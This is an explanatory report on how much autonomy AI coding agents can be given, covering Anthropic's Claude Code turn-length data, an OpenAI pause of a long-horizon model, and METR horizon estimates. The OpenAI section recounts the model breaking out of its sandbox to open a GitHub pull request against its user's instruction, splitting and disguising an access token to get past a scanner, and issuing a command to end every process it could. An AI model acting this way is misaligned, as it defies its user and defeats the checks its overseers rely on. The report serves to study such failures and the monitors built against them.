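Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they are given, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily through new model releases, which suggests that users were also giving existing models more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session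 fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic also contrasts these turns with Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable, since turns are measured in the agent's working time and the horizon in human working time. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about three and a half hours of human work, which is not far below the 50% horizon and well above the 80% horizon. At the same speed, the median turn of about 45 seconds covers less than four minutes of human work. Such a short turn could mean that users are too cautious or that they had only a small job to do.

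The internal results are better evidence for Anthropic's claim, because success rose as interventions fell. Still, they come from expert users of their company's product, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. The evidence supports giving agents longer stretches of work where someone can check the result, but it provides much less information about what agents might do along the way.

### OpenAI pauses a model's internal use

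OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of staff, monitored its use, and soon saw behavior that the tests before deployment had not revealed. When the model reached the limits of its sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent runs, it often kept looking for a way around them, whereas earlier models had usually stopped.

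In one case, the model was improving a public benchmark for training small language models. Its user had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a pull request on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then opened the pull request. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran.

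The tests had missed this partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. Controls that checked one action at a time had a similar weakness, since each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has looked at it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which did no harm because it timed out before running.

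OpenAI then restored limited access. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately strict, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to reduce needless interruptions. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It does not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot use the 3/n rule to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The replay shows that the safeguards work better against known kinds of failure, but not how they would handle a new one. OpenAI relied on limited use and on someone noticing the first failures, as in the staged release of driverless cars.

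This account is compatible with Anthropic's claim, because the two companies looked at different things. Longer turns and fewer interventions are weak evidence about rare actions such as leaving a sandbox. The persistence that helps a model finish a long task can also make it keep trying when a restriction blocks it. A developer could reasonably let such a model work for hours without approval and still tighten its network access.

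### Why caution points two ways

Developers should assume that a model is highly capable when they judge whether it could be dangerous, since underestimating it could leave people unprotected. When they decide what it may do alone, they should assume that it is unreliable. They may therefore need two figures from the same test, a high estimate of the model's ability for judging danger and a low one for deciding how much autonomy to give it.

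For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. METR judged that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control. That judgement is reassuring only if it would still hold at 350 minutes, while a user deciding which tasks to hand over should assume 75 minutes. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was too unreliable to use, so METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

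Errors in testing matter differently for the two decisions:

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject working code | Too low | Underrating a dangerous model |
| Cheating counts as failure | May be too low | Underrating a dangerous model |
| Cheating counts as success | Too high | Granting too much autonomy |
| The model saw the problems in training | Too high | Granting too much autonomy |
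| Tests accept code that maintainers would reject | Too high | Granting too much autonomy |

OpenAI's long-running model found a weakness in its sandbox within an hour, so OpenAI had to build a sandbox that could contain a more capable model than its earlier ones. The model also failed to follow an instruction about where to post its results, and this unreliability meant it needed closer monitoring than its ability alone would suggest.
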